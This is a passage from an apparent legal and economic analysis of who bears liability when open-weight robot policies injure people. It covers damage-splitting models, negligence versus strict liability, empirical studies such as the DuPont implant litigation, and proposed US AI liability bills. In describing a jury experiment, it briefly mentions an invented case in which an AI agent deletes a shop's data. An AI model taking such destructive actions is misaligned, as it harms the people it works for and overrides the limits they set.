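When the developer bears no liability, the makers would gain by paying it to remove the flaw. If each gave the developer 12,000 euros a year, each would save 40,000. A developer that sold its model could add that amount to the price. When the weights are free, a maker that refuses to contribute can still download the corrected version, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

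When the developer pays for all the damage, it would give each maker 10,000 euros for a limiter, since each limiter would save it 30,000. But it doesn't know who the makers are and cannot check whether they fitted the limiters.

An equal split works here because each measure prevents about three times as much harm as it costs. If removing the flaw cost 1.4 million euros, the developer would do it only if its share of liability were above 0.7, but the makers would stop fitting limiters once the developer's share rose above two thirds. No split would then lead the companies to take both measures, although both would still be worthwhile. In general, a suitable split exists only if the two ratios of cost to harm prevented add up to less than one. In the original example, they add up to about 0.63.

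Whether the flaw is worth removing also depends on how many makers use the policy. With fewer than 15, the flaw would cause less than 600,000 euros of harm a year and would not be worth removing. A developer that pays for half the harm has no financial reason to remove it until more than 30 makers use the policy. If the policy is free, the developer may not know how many makers use it, and so may not know whether there are more than 30.

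If courts could identify the cause of each accident, nobody would have to choose how to split liability. The developer would pay for accidents caused by the model's flaw and each maker for those caused by its missing limiter, and all of them would take the right precautions. Good logs are therefore useful even before an accident, because companies have more reason to prevent one if they expect a court to find its cause.

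Courts could achieve much the same result if they knew only how often each cause occurs. Shavell describes proportional liability, under which a company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If nobody takes precautions, the flaw causes four sevenths of the 3.5 million euros in harm, so the developer pays 2 million. If the developer removes the flaw, it pays nothing. Accurate rates would be hard to get, since they would require accident data from many makers.

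Under the traditional rule, a company is liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If the released weights are never more than 25 per cent likely to be the cause, as in the earlier case with four equally likely causes, the developer never pays and has no financial reason to improve the weights.

### Robot makers that cannot pay

These results change if some makers are judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. That person treats the accident as if it cost only $30,000 and so takes too little care.

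The same can happen with the visitor's injury. If each accident costs 400,000 euros, then 30,000 euros of expected harm means a 7.5 per cent chance of an accident each year. An uninsured robot maker with only 50,000 euros in assets can lose no more than that, so a limiter saves it at most 3,750 euros a year, and it won't spend 10,000 euros on one. Even if the law made it liable for all the harm, it would need assets of about 133,000 euros before the limiter paid for itself.

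Companies in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. If the maker insured itself for the full 400,000 euros, seven eighths of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid. Insurance would help most where the insurer can check what its customer does. An insurer can easily check whether a robot has a force limiter, but would struggle to judge whether the fine-tuning recordings included enough people.

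Now suppose 20 of the 50 makers have only 50,000 euros each, and the developer's share is one half. Those 20 makers fit no limiters, which causes 600,000 euros of harm a year. Leaving aside years in which the same maker has more than one accident, the cost is divided as follows.

| Who bears the harm from the missing limiters | Each company owes only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
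| The 20 makers | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Developer | 300,000 | 525,000 |
| Victims | 225,000 | 0 |

According to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, joint and several liability can make one wrongdoer "an insurer of another". It protects the victims here, but it gives none of the 20 makers more reason to fit a limiter, because they lose the same 50,000 euros after an accident under either rule.

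The developer now has a strong interest in those limiters, because all 20 would cost 200,000 euros a year and save it 525,000. Shavell recommends making a solvent company liable for a poorer one if it has some control over the poorer one's behaviour, as a large contractor does over its subcontractor. A developer that hosts its policy could refuse to connect a robot without a limiter. A developer that publishes its weights could require a limiter in its licence, but would seldom find out who ignored the requirement.

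Joint and several liability can still improve the developer's own work. Suppose the developer's share is 0.2. If it owes only that share, removing the flaw saves it 400,000 euros a year, too little to justify spending 600,000 to do so. Under joint and several liability, it must also cover what the 20 poor makers cannot pay. Removing the flaw then saves it 940,000 euros a year, so it removes the flaw.

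This can go wrong if the developer isn't rich either. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one company's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. Suppose the developer has only 1 million euros to lose, its share is one half, and costs match the yearly average. If it owes only its own share, it can pay 600,000 to remove the flaw and 300,000 for accidents without limiters and still survive, whereas leaving the flaw would bankrupt it. Under joint and several liability, the accidents without limiters cost it 525,000. It would then go bankrupt even if it removed the flaw, so it has no financial reason to spend the 600,000.

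Kornhauser and Revesz therefore conclude that neither rule always prevents more harm. Joint and several liability suits a large chip company, but it may be too much for a start-up whose policy many poor companies use. They add that the domino effect disappears if one company's risk of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

### A developer that may decide not to release

A developer can avoid all these costs by not releasing its policy. Suppose again that everyone can pay. Releasing the policy earns the developer 400,000 euros a year through its reputation and sales of other products, and each of the fifty makers gains 60,000 euros a year from using it.

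If the developer pays for none of the harm, it releases the policy without removing the flaw. Society gains 900,000 euros, which is the total benefit of 3.4 million minus the total cost of 2.5 million. If the developer pays for half the harm, even the cheapest way to release the policy costs it 600,000 euros, which is more than it earns, so it releases nothing and society gains nothing. Society would have gained 2.3 million euros if the developer had removed the flaw and released the policy.

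No share of liability leads the developer both to release the policy and to remove the flaw, because it releases the policy only if its share is at most 0.2 and removes the flaw only if its share is above 0.3. Charging makers for the policy would easily solve this, since the developer is short by 200,000 euros a year, or 4,000 per maker. A developer facing more liability might therefore start to sell or host its policy instead of abandoning it. This would mainly hurt users who cannot pay, such as students and small laboratories.

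Withholding a policy is the right decision if releasing it would do more harm than good. But a developer that captures only a small part of the benefits will sometimes withhold a policy whose benefits exceed its harms. This is one reason Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to general strict liability for large AI models. When a court decides whether a release was careless, it can consider the benefits to other people, such as the 3 million euros a year that the makers gain here.

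### Negligence compared with strict liability

Negligence also avoids the problem of choosing a share. In the example with fifty makers, a court should find the developer careless if it fails to spend 600,000 euros to prevent 2 million euros of harm. If every maker has fitted a limiter but the developer has left the flaw in place, the developer is the only careless company and pays the full 2 million. Likewise, a maker that fits no limiter pays for all the harm that results. Both precautions therefore remain worthwhile to the companies even if removing the flaw costs 1.4 million. Shavell credits this result for several wrongdoers to Landes and Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980).

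This result holds only if the careless company pays for all the harm it could have prevented. Kornhauser and Revesz show that it fails if a court attributes part of the damage to a company that was careful. The careless company then pays for only part of the damage and the victim cannot recover the rest, so being careless costs the company less.

Courts also need much more information under negligence than under strict liability, because they have to measure the harm and also work out how much care was reasonable and how much the company took. A court can easily see whether a developer ran a test with people walking up to the robot, but it may never learn how thoroughly the staff searched the training recordings for bad examples. The developer may then neglect the search, because it can meet the court's standard without searching thoroughly. If companies cannot predict the standard, they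 may spend too much on safety to avoid being found negligent.

American law already relies mostly on negligence for flaws in released weights. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) explains that courts apply negligence mainly to design defects, which affect every unit, and typically reserve strict liability for isolated faults, such as a mouse in a bottle of cola. European product liability is strict for both kinds of defect, so courts there have to divide the cost between companies that may all have been careful.

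Strict liability controls the amount of a risky activity better than negligence does. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the price of its robots leaves out the cost of those accidents and customers buy too many robots. Under strict liability, the robot maker has to include that cost in its price. This works less well when a developer gives a policy away for free, because the developer has no price to raise and can only choose whether to release the policy.

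Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, uses a similar argument to support strict liability for the most advanced AI. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence covers only the precautions a company takes, not its decision to build or release a dangerous system that nobody knows how to make safer. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A robot policy that tends to strike people, and that nobody can fix, would be a similar case.

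Negligence can also work better than strict liability when a company is judgment-proof. Suppose a robot maker has 100,000 euros, and a limiter costing 10,000 a year reduces the annual chance of a 400,000-euro accident from 15 to 7.5 per cent. Under strict liability, the limiter cuts the maker's expected loss from 15,000 to 7,500 euros, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, a maker with a limiter owes nothing, so the maker buys one to save the full 15,000 euros.

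That advantage does not always hold. It would not help the maker with only 50,000 euros in the earlier example, because a limiter would cost that maker more than it could save under either rule. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that negligence can produce better, equal or worse results than strict liability once an economic model includes what actually caused the harm.

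The cost of lawsuits also doesn't clearly favor either strict liability or negligence. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Strict liability probably leads to more claims, but each negligence claim costs more because the court must examine the company's conduct.

### When safety rules apply only to the company that adapts the model

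Regulation can also change how much safety work one company leaves to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models minimum safety standards rather than liability. In the paper, a "generalist", much like the AI developer, builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", much like the robot maker, adapts it for a particular use.

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist builds the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises its safety to β₁ and sells the result. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

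In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution. If the generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

generalist = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. If all three equal 1 and the companies divide the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, so the final level of safety is 0.5.

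Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the level the product already had. The generalist can then stop spending on safety, because the specialist will do all the work to reach 0.49, since it still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

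Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple model there is always some weak standard for the specialist alone that lowers safety, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both receive some. The effect is larger when the generalist receives a larger share of the revenue, and it disappears if the standard is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached anyway. It also occurs in versions of the model where customers pay for performance as well as safety. In one of these, with three specialists, a standard for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

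Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and a final level of 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and, with equal shares, each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company would gain if both spent more on safety, but without regulation neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Standards solve this problem by requiring both to spend more.

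The EU's rules for warehouse robots resemble the version of the model that led to a bad outcome, because machinery law places nearly all its duties on the robot maker. A developer that sells or hosts its policy could respond by leaving more of the safety work to its customers. This may not happen in practice, because the model assumes that buyers pay more for safer products and that the generalist can predict exactly how the specialist will respond.

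The proof does not cover a policy that earns its developer nothing. A generalist with no share of the revenue spends nothing on safety even without regulation, so a weak standard cannot reduce its spending. A chip company that gives away a policy to sell computers is closer to the proof's assumptions, because it earns more when its customers' robots sell well.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for flaws

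These calculations all assume that the companies know the risks. In practice, the developer first has to find the flaw, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage it from looking. Test results may help victims prove that the model caused their injuries, and may show that the developer knew of the danger. In the United States, such knowledge can lead to punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish reckless conduct. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have similar reasons to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan notes that no comparable system yet governs AI development in the United States.

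Suppose the developer in the fifty-maker example pays for half the harm and does not know whether its policy has the flaw. The chance that it does is 50 per cent, and a test costs 100,000 euros.

| Decision | Every victim can prove the cause | Without test records, only one victim in five can |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Test, and remove any flaw | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Test, but leave any flaw | 600,000 | 600,000 |

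Testing and removing any flaw is the developer's cheapest choice if every victim can prove the cause of their harm, but if most victims need the developer's own records to prove it, the developer saves 300,000 euros by not testing.

Ramakrishnan adds that open release can make this worse. A hosted service can keep records of how people use a model, but the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which downloaded model the attacker used. Developers may therefore face less liability for the riskier form of release. The problem should be smaller for robots, because the robot usually remains at the scene and may hold a copy of the weights. But the victim still can't get the developer's early tests without a court order.

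Strict liability is one possible remedy, since a developer that must pay in any case gains less from claiming ignorance. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial cure at best. Evidence that the developer knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Proof of causation would also hurt the developer more, because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness as well. Under negligence, a developer that chooses a riskier form of release without good reason at least increases its chance of losing in court.

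*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) finds that, under either strict liability or negligence, a company can be better off not knowing its own risk when insurance is available. Knowing the risk helps the company prevent accidents, but may also reveal that it belongs in a risk class with higher premiums.

Another reply is to make ignorance less useful in court. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer, without further evidence, that a developer was careless if its AI model behaves in a clearly flawed way. The visitor would still have to trace the fault to the released weights, as with the European presumption for obvious malfunctions. The European Directive's development risk defence likewise does not excuse a developer that failed to look for the defect. These rules move the developer towards the middle column of the table,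 where testing is worth its cost.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of advanced AI. Weil was responding to an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan still considers liability insufficient and wants government bodies or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate risks properly. In the fifty-maker example, compulsory testing with records that victims could use would change the developer's decision, because if the test revealed the flaw, removing it would cost 600,000 euros a year and leaving it would cost 1 million.

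## Evidence on how suppliers and juries respond to liability

Economic theory predicts that a developer may withhold a useful robot policy if it faces too much liability, and that how courts divide damages affects how much care each company takes. Researchers have tested similar predictions on medical plastics and accidental deaths. One maker of driving software published its code a month after receiving a regulator's letter. None of this evidence comes from a court dividing damages over an open robot policy, so it applies to robots only by analogy.

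### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. It made them with a plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the implant in 1983, but surgeons later noticed that it was breaking apart and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and the patients then sought compensation from DuPont.

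Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that 1,605 patients and spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million, or more than $60,000 per lawsuit. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants.

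Since the 1950s DuPont had told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers had to rely on their own medical judgment. The component-supplier doctrine backed that position, and DuPont's court victories suggest that it worked. But winning cost so much that suppliers left anyway. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling to makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told its customers it would phase out such sales within about a year. A 1995 survey for an industry association found that about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the customer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

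Galasso and Luo use a small model to explain why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose that at price p a share 1 − p of implant makers buy the plastic, and that each unit sold brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l. Its profit is:

(p − l)(1 − p)

The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. As l rises, so does the price, and fewer implant makers buy. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay a price that covers it, so the supplier does better to sell only to other industries. The developer of a free policy would reach that point sooner, unless it earns money from the release in some other way.

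### The fall in implant patents

To measure the effect on new products, Galasso and Luo compared US patents on implants with those on other medical devices. They wrote a program that searched for device names such as "hip" and "stent" together with words such as "implantable". If it flagged at least 80 per cent of the patents in a narrow patent subclass, they counted the whole subclass as implants. The main comparison covers 46,645 patents filed from 1985 to 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could have discouraged inventors directly.

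The estimate uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the implant group, so anything that affects all medical devices equally cancels out. By this estimate, the average implant subclass would have had 1.54 patents a year after 1990 if suppliers' liability risk had not changed. It had 0.56 fewer, or 36 per cent less. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, when a gap opened that was still widening in 1995.

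Hospital data show no significant fall in implant procedures, so lower demand from patients probably does not explain the decline in implant patenting. Shifts in companies' research to other devices explain at most 17 per cent of it. Foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, had a much smaller fall in implant patenting than American companies. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the preferred estimate. Patenting declined among companies of every size, though less among the six largest, which could better afford to give suppliers guarantees. Polymer patents did not fall significantly, even at DuPont.

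Galasso and Luo (2022) report the same pattern in the published version. The 2019 version estimates that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That estimate does not fully count the injuries that failed implants would have caused, so it does not show whether the extra liability did more harm than good.

Liability does not always discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo cite an earlier study in which large American companies that spent more on liability insurance also tended to do more research. They also found that medical device patenting fell after states reduced doctors' liability. One explanation is that liability makes safer designs more valuable. Luo and Galasso later found that lawsuits against leading device companies reduced new product introductions in the device categories concerned, but not in others, and did not slow patenting.

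The damage in the implant case depended on three conditions: a few large suppliers could easily give up the market, many of their customers were small enough to go bankrupt, and nobody could predict the harm well enough to insure against it or agree by contract who would pay for it. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence and robotics as fields where the same conditions may arise.

### What Congress changed in 1998

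Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. When he signed it, President Clinton said that no court had ever found these suppliers liable, but that they feared defence costs far above their profits (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998). The Act therefore deals largely with how a supplier can get out of a lawsuit.

Under the Act, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is generally liable in only three situations:

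- it counts as the implant's manufacturer
- it acted as a seller of the implant
- its material did not match the contract or an applicable specification, including one the supplier itself published, and this caused the harm.

The supplier can ask the court at the start of the case to dismiss the claim. Until the court decides, the patient generally cannot demand the supplier's documents, except those relevant to whether the material met its specifications. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer as well.

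Within 90 days of the final judgment against the manufacturer, the patient can ask the court to bring a dismissed supplier back into the case. The court may do so if the evidence shows that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the harm, and that the patient is unlikely to recover everything from the other defendants. This protects patients when the manufacturer cannot pay the judgment, but they must show the supplier's negligence with little access to its records.

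Galasso and Luo report that implant patenting recovered four to five years after the Act. They treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also looked for other materials and given suppliers stronger guarantees. In 1999 Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supplies. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all of them.

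If a law like this covered robot policies and the released weights were at fault, the warehouse visitor's claim against the developer would depend heavily on the model card. If the card specified that the policy slows down near people, the visitor could keep the developer in the case. Otherwise, the developer would leave the case at the start and return only if it had been negligent and the robot maker could not pay. Developers would then have a reason to promise as little as possible.

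### How a robot policy differs from a plastic

Robot makers would keep their copies of a model after its developer withdrew it, so they would not face the sudden shortage that implant makers faced when chemical companies stopped selling them plastics. They would lose later versions and corrections, and the developer could still face claims over the old weights. Liability would therefore mainly affect whether the developer releases its next model, and whether it publishes the weights or hosts them.

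The plastic also did not determine how the jaw joint moved. Vitek chose to build a joint from it, and DuPont could do little to make that joint safer except refuse to sell. A robot policy determines the movement that injures the visitor, and the developer can often improve the policy. Some lawsuits against developers would be justified, and the threat of them would give developers a reason to test better. The 36 per cent fall in patents is a warning about lawsuits that do little to improve safety, but it is a poor guide to the effects of liability for faulty weights.

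Suppliers also differ in how easily they can leave a market. One market study estimated that polymer sales for implants brought in 0.005 per cent as much revenue as sales to other industries. A chip company that publishes robot policies could likewise stop publishing them and keep most of its business. A start-up that makes nothing else would have to charge more, buy insurance, host its policy itself or close.

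### Accidental deaths after liability reform

Most American states have limited joint and several liability, often by requiring that a defendant bear at least half the blame before it can owe the full damages. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) found that accidental death rates fell after such reforms, although supporters of the old rule might expect companies with money to become more careless.

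The study used every death certificate filed in the United States from 1981 to 2004, when there were about 97,000 accidental deaths a year. It left out car accidents, because many other state laws affect them, and illegal drug overdoses, because they seldom lead to lawsuits. It also allowed each state's death rate to follow its own trend. The fall after reform was statistically significant and grew over time. Safer workplaces are unlikely to explain the fall, because it was concentrated among young children and the elderly. Better medical care is also an unlikely explanation, because deaths in hospitals did not fall more than deaths elsewhere.

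In the published version, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) offer an explanation based on "judgment-proof" defendants, who are too poor to pay the full damages. Under joint and several liability, a victim who can collect everything from a rich company has little reason to sue a poor one. If the rich company owes only its own share, it gains by bringing the poor one into court, because any blame the court assigns to the poor company reduces what the rich one owes. The poor company then has more to lose from an accident.

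A robot maker with 50,000 euros in assets might be able to lower its annual risk of a serious accident by 7.5 percentage points with a 3,000-euro inspection. If it ends up in court after only half of its accidents, the inspection saves it 1,875 euros a year on average, which is less than the inspection's price. If the developer always brings it into court, the saving rises to 3,750 euros and the inspection is worth buying. The effect should be weaker in the warehouse case, because the robot carries its maker's name and the visitor would probably sue the maker anyway.

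The finding is also disputed. Carvell and colleagues note that Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found the same reforms had no significant effect on accidental deaths other than those from car accidents. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the studies treated drug overdoses and state trends, so the result depends on reasonable but debatable choices.

Their own theory gives another reason for caution about robots. It distinguishes precautions that can replace each other from precautions that work only together. A policy that slows the robot near people and a strong force limiter can often replace each other, because either one may prevent the injury. For such precautions, the 2009 model predicts that the reform leaves companies with too little reason to take care. The reform also leaves victims unable to collect the poor company's share, even if it reduces deaths.

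### openpilot: from a product to a download

In 2016 George Hotz's start-up comma.ai planned to sell the Comma One, a kit to add driver assistance to certain Honda and Acura cars. On 27 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator, sent the company a letter demanding information about the kit and warning that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect (Fortune, 2016).

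The letter contained 15 questions. The first, reproduced in The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016), was how the kit is installed in a vehicle. Hotz had until 10 November to reply or face a fine of $21,000 a day. According to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016), the regulator asked only for a delay. But on 28 October Hotz cancelled the kit on Twitter, complaining that the regulator had opened with threats. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that the regulator never meant to shut the company down, and that the duty to answer under oath helped scare Hotz off.

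On 30 November comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, and plans for the hardware to run it. DuPont had responded to legal risk by withdrawing its material, whereas comma.ai withdrew the finished product but gave everyone the means to build one. A regulator can stop a company from selling a kit much more easily than it can stop thousands of drivers from assembling their own, and a driver who assembles one takes over much of the robot maker's role.

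This fits Nobel and colleagues' concern that an irrevocable open release can carry less legal risk than a controlled one. But it is only one case, and the pressure came from a regulator, not from injured people. The company may also have had business reasons, since the release probably accelerated its larger plans, according to Fortune (2016). The events of 2016 also cannot show whether openpilot caused more or fewer accidents than the finished kit would have.

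### Who gets the blame when the AI cannot

In a lawsuit over a robot, jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign that blame. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each two of four invented cases. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, a man damaged his kidneys on a weight-loss plan, a chatbot leaked an unpublished novel, and an AI agent deleted a shop's data. Each victim lost $100,000.

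The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault. About 36 per cent blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave the same first answers about the leaked novel but reassigned the AI's 15 per cent differently. The last column assumes that the victim's share of the fault reduces the damages and that both defendants can pay.

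| Answer | Victim | AI company | User | AI system | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| One raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| One shifted blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. In 71 of these (73 per cent), the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share of the blame. A proportional increase in everyone else's share would explain many of those cases, but in 27 per cent of the answers the victim or user received more than such an increase would give them. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but these participants blamed the AI without any lawyer suggesting it.

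In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule with a threshold, such as the one that makes a company liable for the whole sum once it bears 51 per cent of the fault. A calculator showed them what each answer would mean in money. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without one. Across all the rules, the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6). None of those who crossed it mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, citing a promise that was not in the case.

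Real juries may respond more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that juries less often put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where this bars all compensation. That study compared states, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The experiment isolates the effect of the rule better, but its participants read one paragraph per case, heard no witnesses and decided alone.

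None of the four cases involved a robot, and in each the victim had contributed to the loss. Jurors would probably shift less blame to a visitor who merely walked up to a pallet. The experiment also treated the AI's developer and deployer as one company, but in a case over downloaded weights, a jury would have to divide the AI's share of the blame between the developer and the robot maker. The closest evidence on how they would divide it is a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues, in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

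## Proposals for a different split

Under both American and European law, the visitor fares worst when the robot maker's fine-tuning caused the accident and the robot maker has little money. The developer released sound weights and the warehouse was not careless, so neither owes anything. If the robot maker has 50,000 euros and no insurance, the visitor never receives the other 350,000.

Lawmakers, campaigners and scholars have proposed several ways to change this. The table applies each of them to that case.

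| Proposal | Visitor collects | Who bears the 400,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| More liability for developers | 400,000, if the law covers the policy and a court finds it defective | Developer 350,000, robot maker 50,000 |
| Duties on developer and deployer | 400,000 | Warehouse 350,000, robot maker 50,000 |
| One party that answers to the victim | 400,000, if that party is an insurer | Insurer 350,000, robot maker 50,000 |
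| Liability that follows control | 50,000 | Visitor 350,000, robot maker 50,000 |
| Safe harbour for developers | 50,000 | Visitor 350,000, robot maker 50,000 |
| Compulsory insurance | 400,000 | The robot maker's insurer |

### More liability for developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for American states. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would place the most capable AI models under a state's ordinary product liability law. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable for disasters, even if the model had no defect.

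| | Product liability bill | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Any harm that state product liability law covers | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who is liable | Developers, distributors and deployers who helped cause the harm, jointly and severally | Frontier developers only, jointly and severally |
| Open weights | The developer remains the manufacturer after routine fine-tuning | The developer is liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release |
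| Main exceptions | Models that someone else has substantially altered | Deployers, integrators and universities |
| Indemnities in favour of the developer | Void | Void |

The ARCH Act would probably not cover a robot policy today. It applies only to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. One pass through GR00T 2's recordings takes about 2.8 × 10²² operations under the earlier assumptions, so the developer would need about 3,600 passes to reach the threshold. The bill's text ties the threshold to the developer, so a large company might still qualify because of a language model it trained separately. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), ties it to the model. The model must also be capable of causing a disaster on the scale the bill describes.

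The visitor's injury alone is far below that scale, but the bill counts the combined harm from all of a developer's models over twelve months. In the earlier example with fifty robot makers, the flaw causes 2 million euros of harm a year, equal to five accidents like the visitor's. Accidents would have to be 100 times as common to reach 500 injuries.

The product liability bill covers more policies because it sets no minimum amount of computation for a model. To count as a frontier model under the bill, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be able to kill or seriously injure someone if it runs without meaningful human control. A policy that interprets instructions, plans movements and controls a heavy arm arguably meets both conditions. A policy built only to stack one kind of box in a fenced area would not count,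 because the bill excludes models for a single, well-defined task. The bill has no exemption for universities, so a small laboratory could become a "frontier developer".

If the released weights were at fault, the visitor could collect the full 400,000 euros from either the developer or the robot maker. This would be a large change in American states where a defendant with 45 per cent of the fault owes only that share. When dividing the cost between the companies, the court would consider which one knew more about the model's behaviour, and that would usually increase the developer's share.

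The bill would change the fine-tuning case even more. A developer would avoid liability only by proving that someone altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would never count as such an alteration, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. Publishing the weights enables almost any change. The visitor would still have to prove that the model was defective, but the court would consider how well its safeguards withstood fine-tuning. It might judge them too weak if the model stopped slowing down for people after one day of training in an empty aisle.

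In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Future of Life Institute argues that the companies best placed to prevent harm are the least accountable for it. The argument is persuasive for the original training data and tests, which only the developer sees, but less so for the fine-tuning recordings, which only the robot maker sees.

The main objection is that such liability could end open release. In the earlier example, a developer that earned 400,000 euros a year from a free policy withheld it when it had to pay for half the harm. Such liability would add the cost of other companies' mistakes. Supporters can reply that a developer could fine-tune its own policy in a hundred ordinary ways before release and check whether the safe behaviour survives. That reply justifies liability for safeguards that disappear in normal use, but it does not justify holding the developer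 liable for nearly every change that open weights make possible.

The ARCH Act would limit the developer's risk by ending its liability under the bill five years after the weights are released. For weights released in April 2026, that liability would end in April 2031, even if robots were still running them. Victims of later accidents would have to rely on negligence and ordinary product liability, which the bill preserves.

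Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. At the same hearing, several Republican senators emphasised competition with China.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill that treats every AI system as a product. In a statement from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a toy car, where parents can sue the maker if a defect injures their child.

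The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would make a developer liable for careless design, poor warnings and broken promises about the product. The developer would be strictly liable if the product were defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

The bill contains no exception for free or open-source software, and its test for a defect applies at the time of "sale or distribution", so a developer would struggle to argue that a free download falls outside the law. The bill counts fine-tuning as part of design, so a robot maker that fine-tunes a policy would also be a developer.

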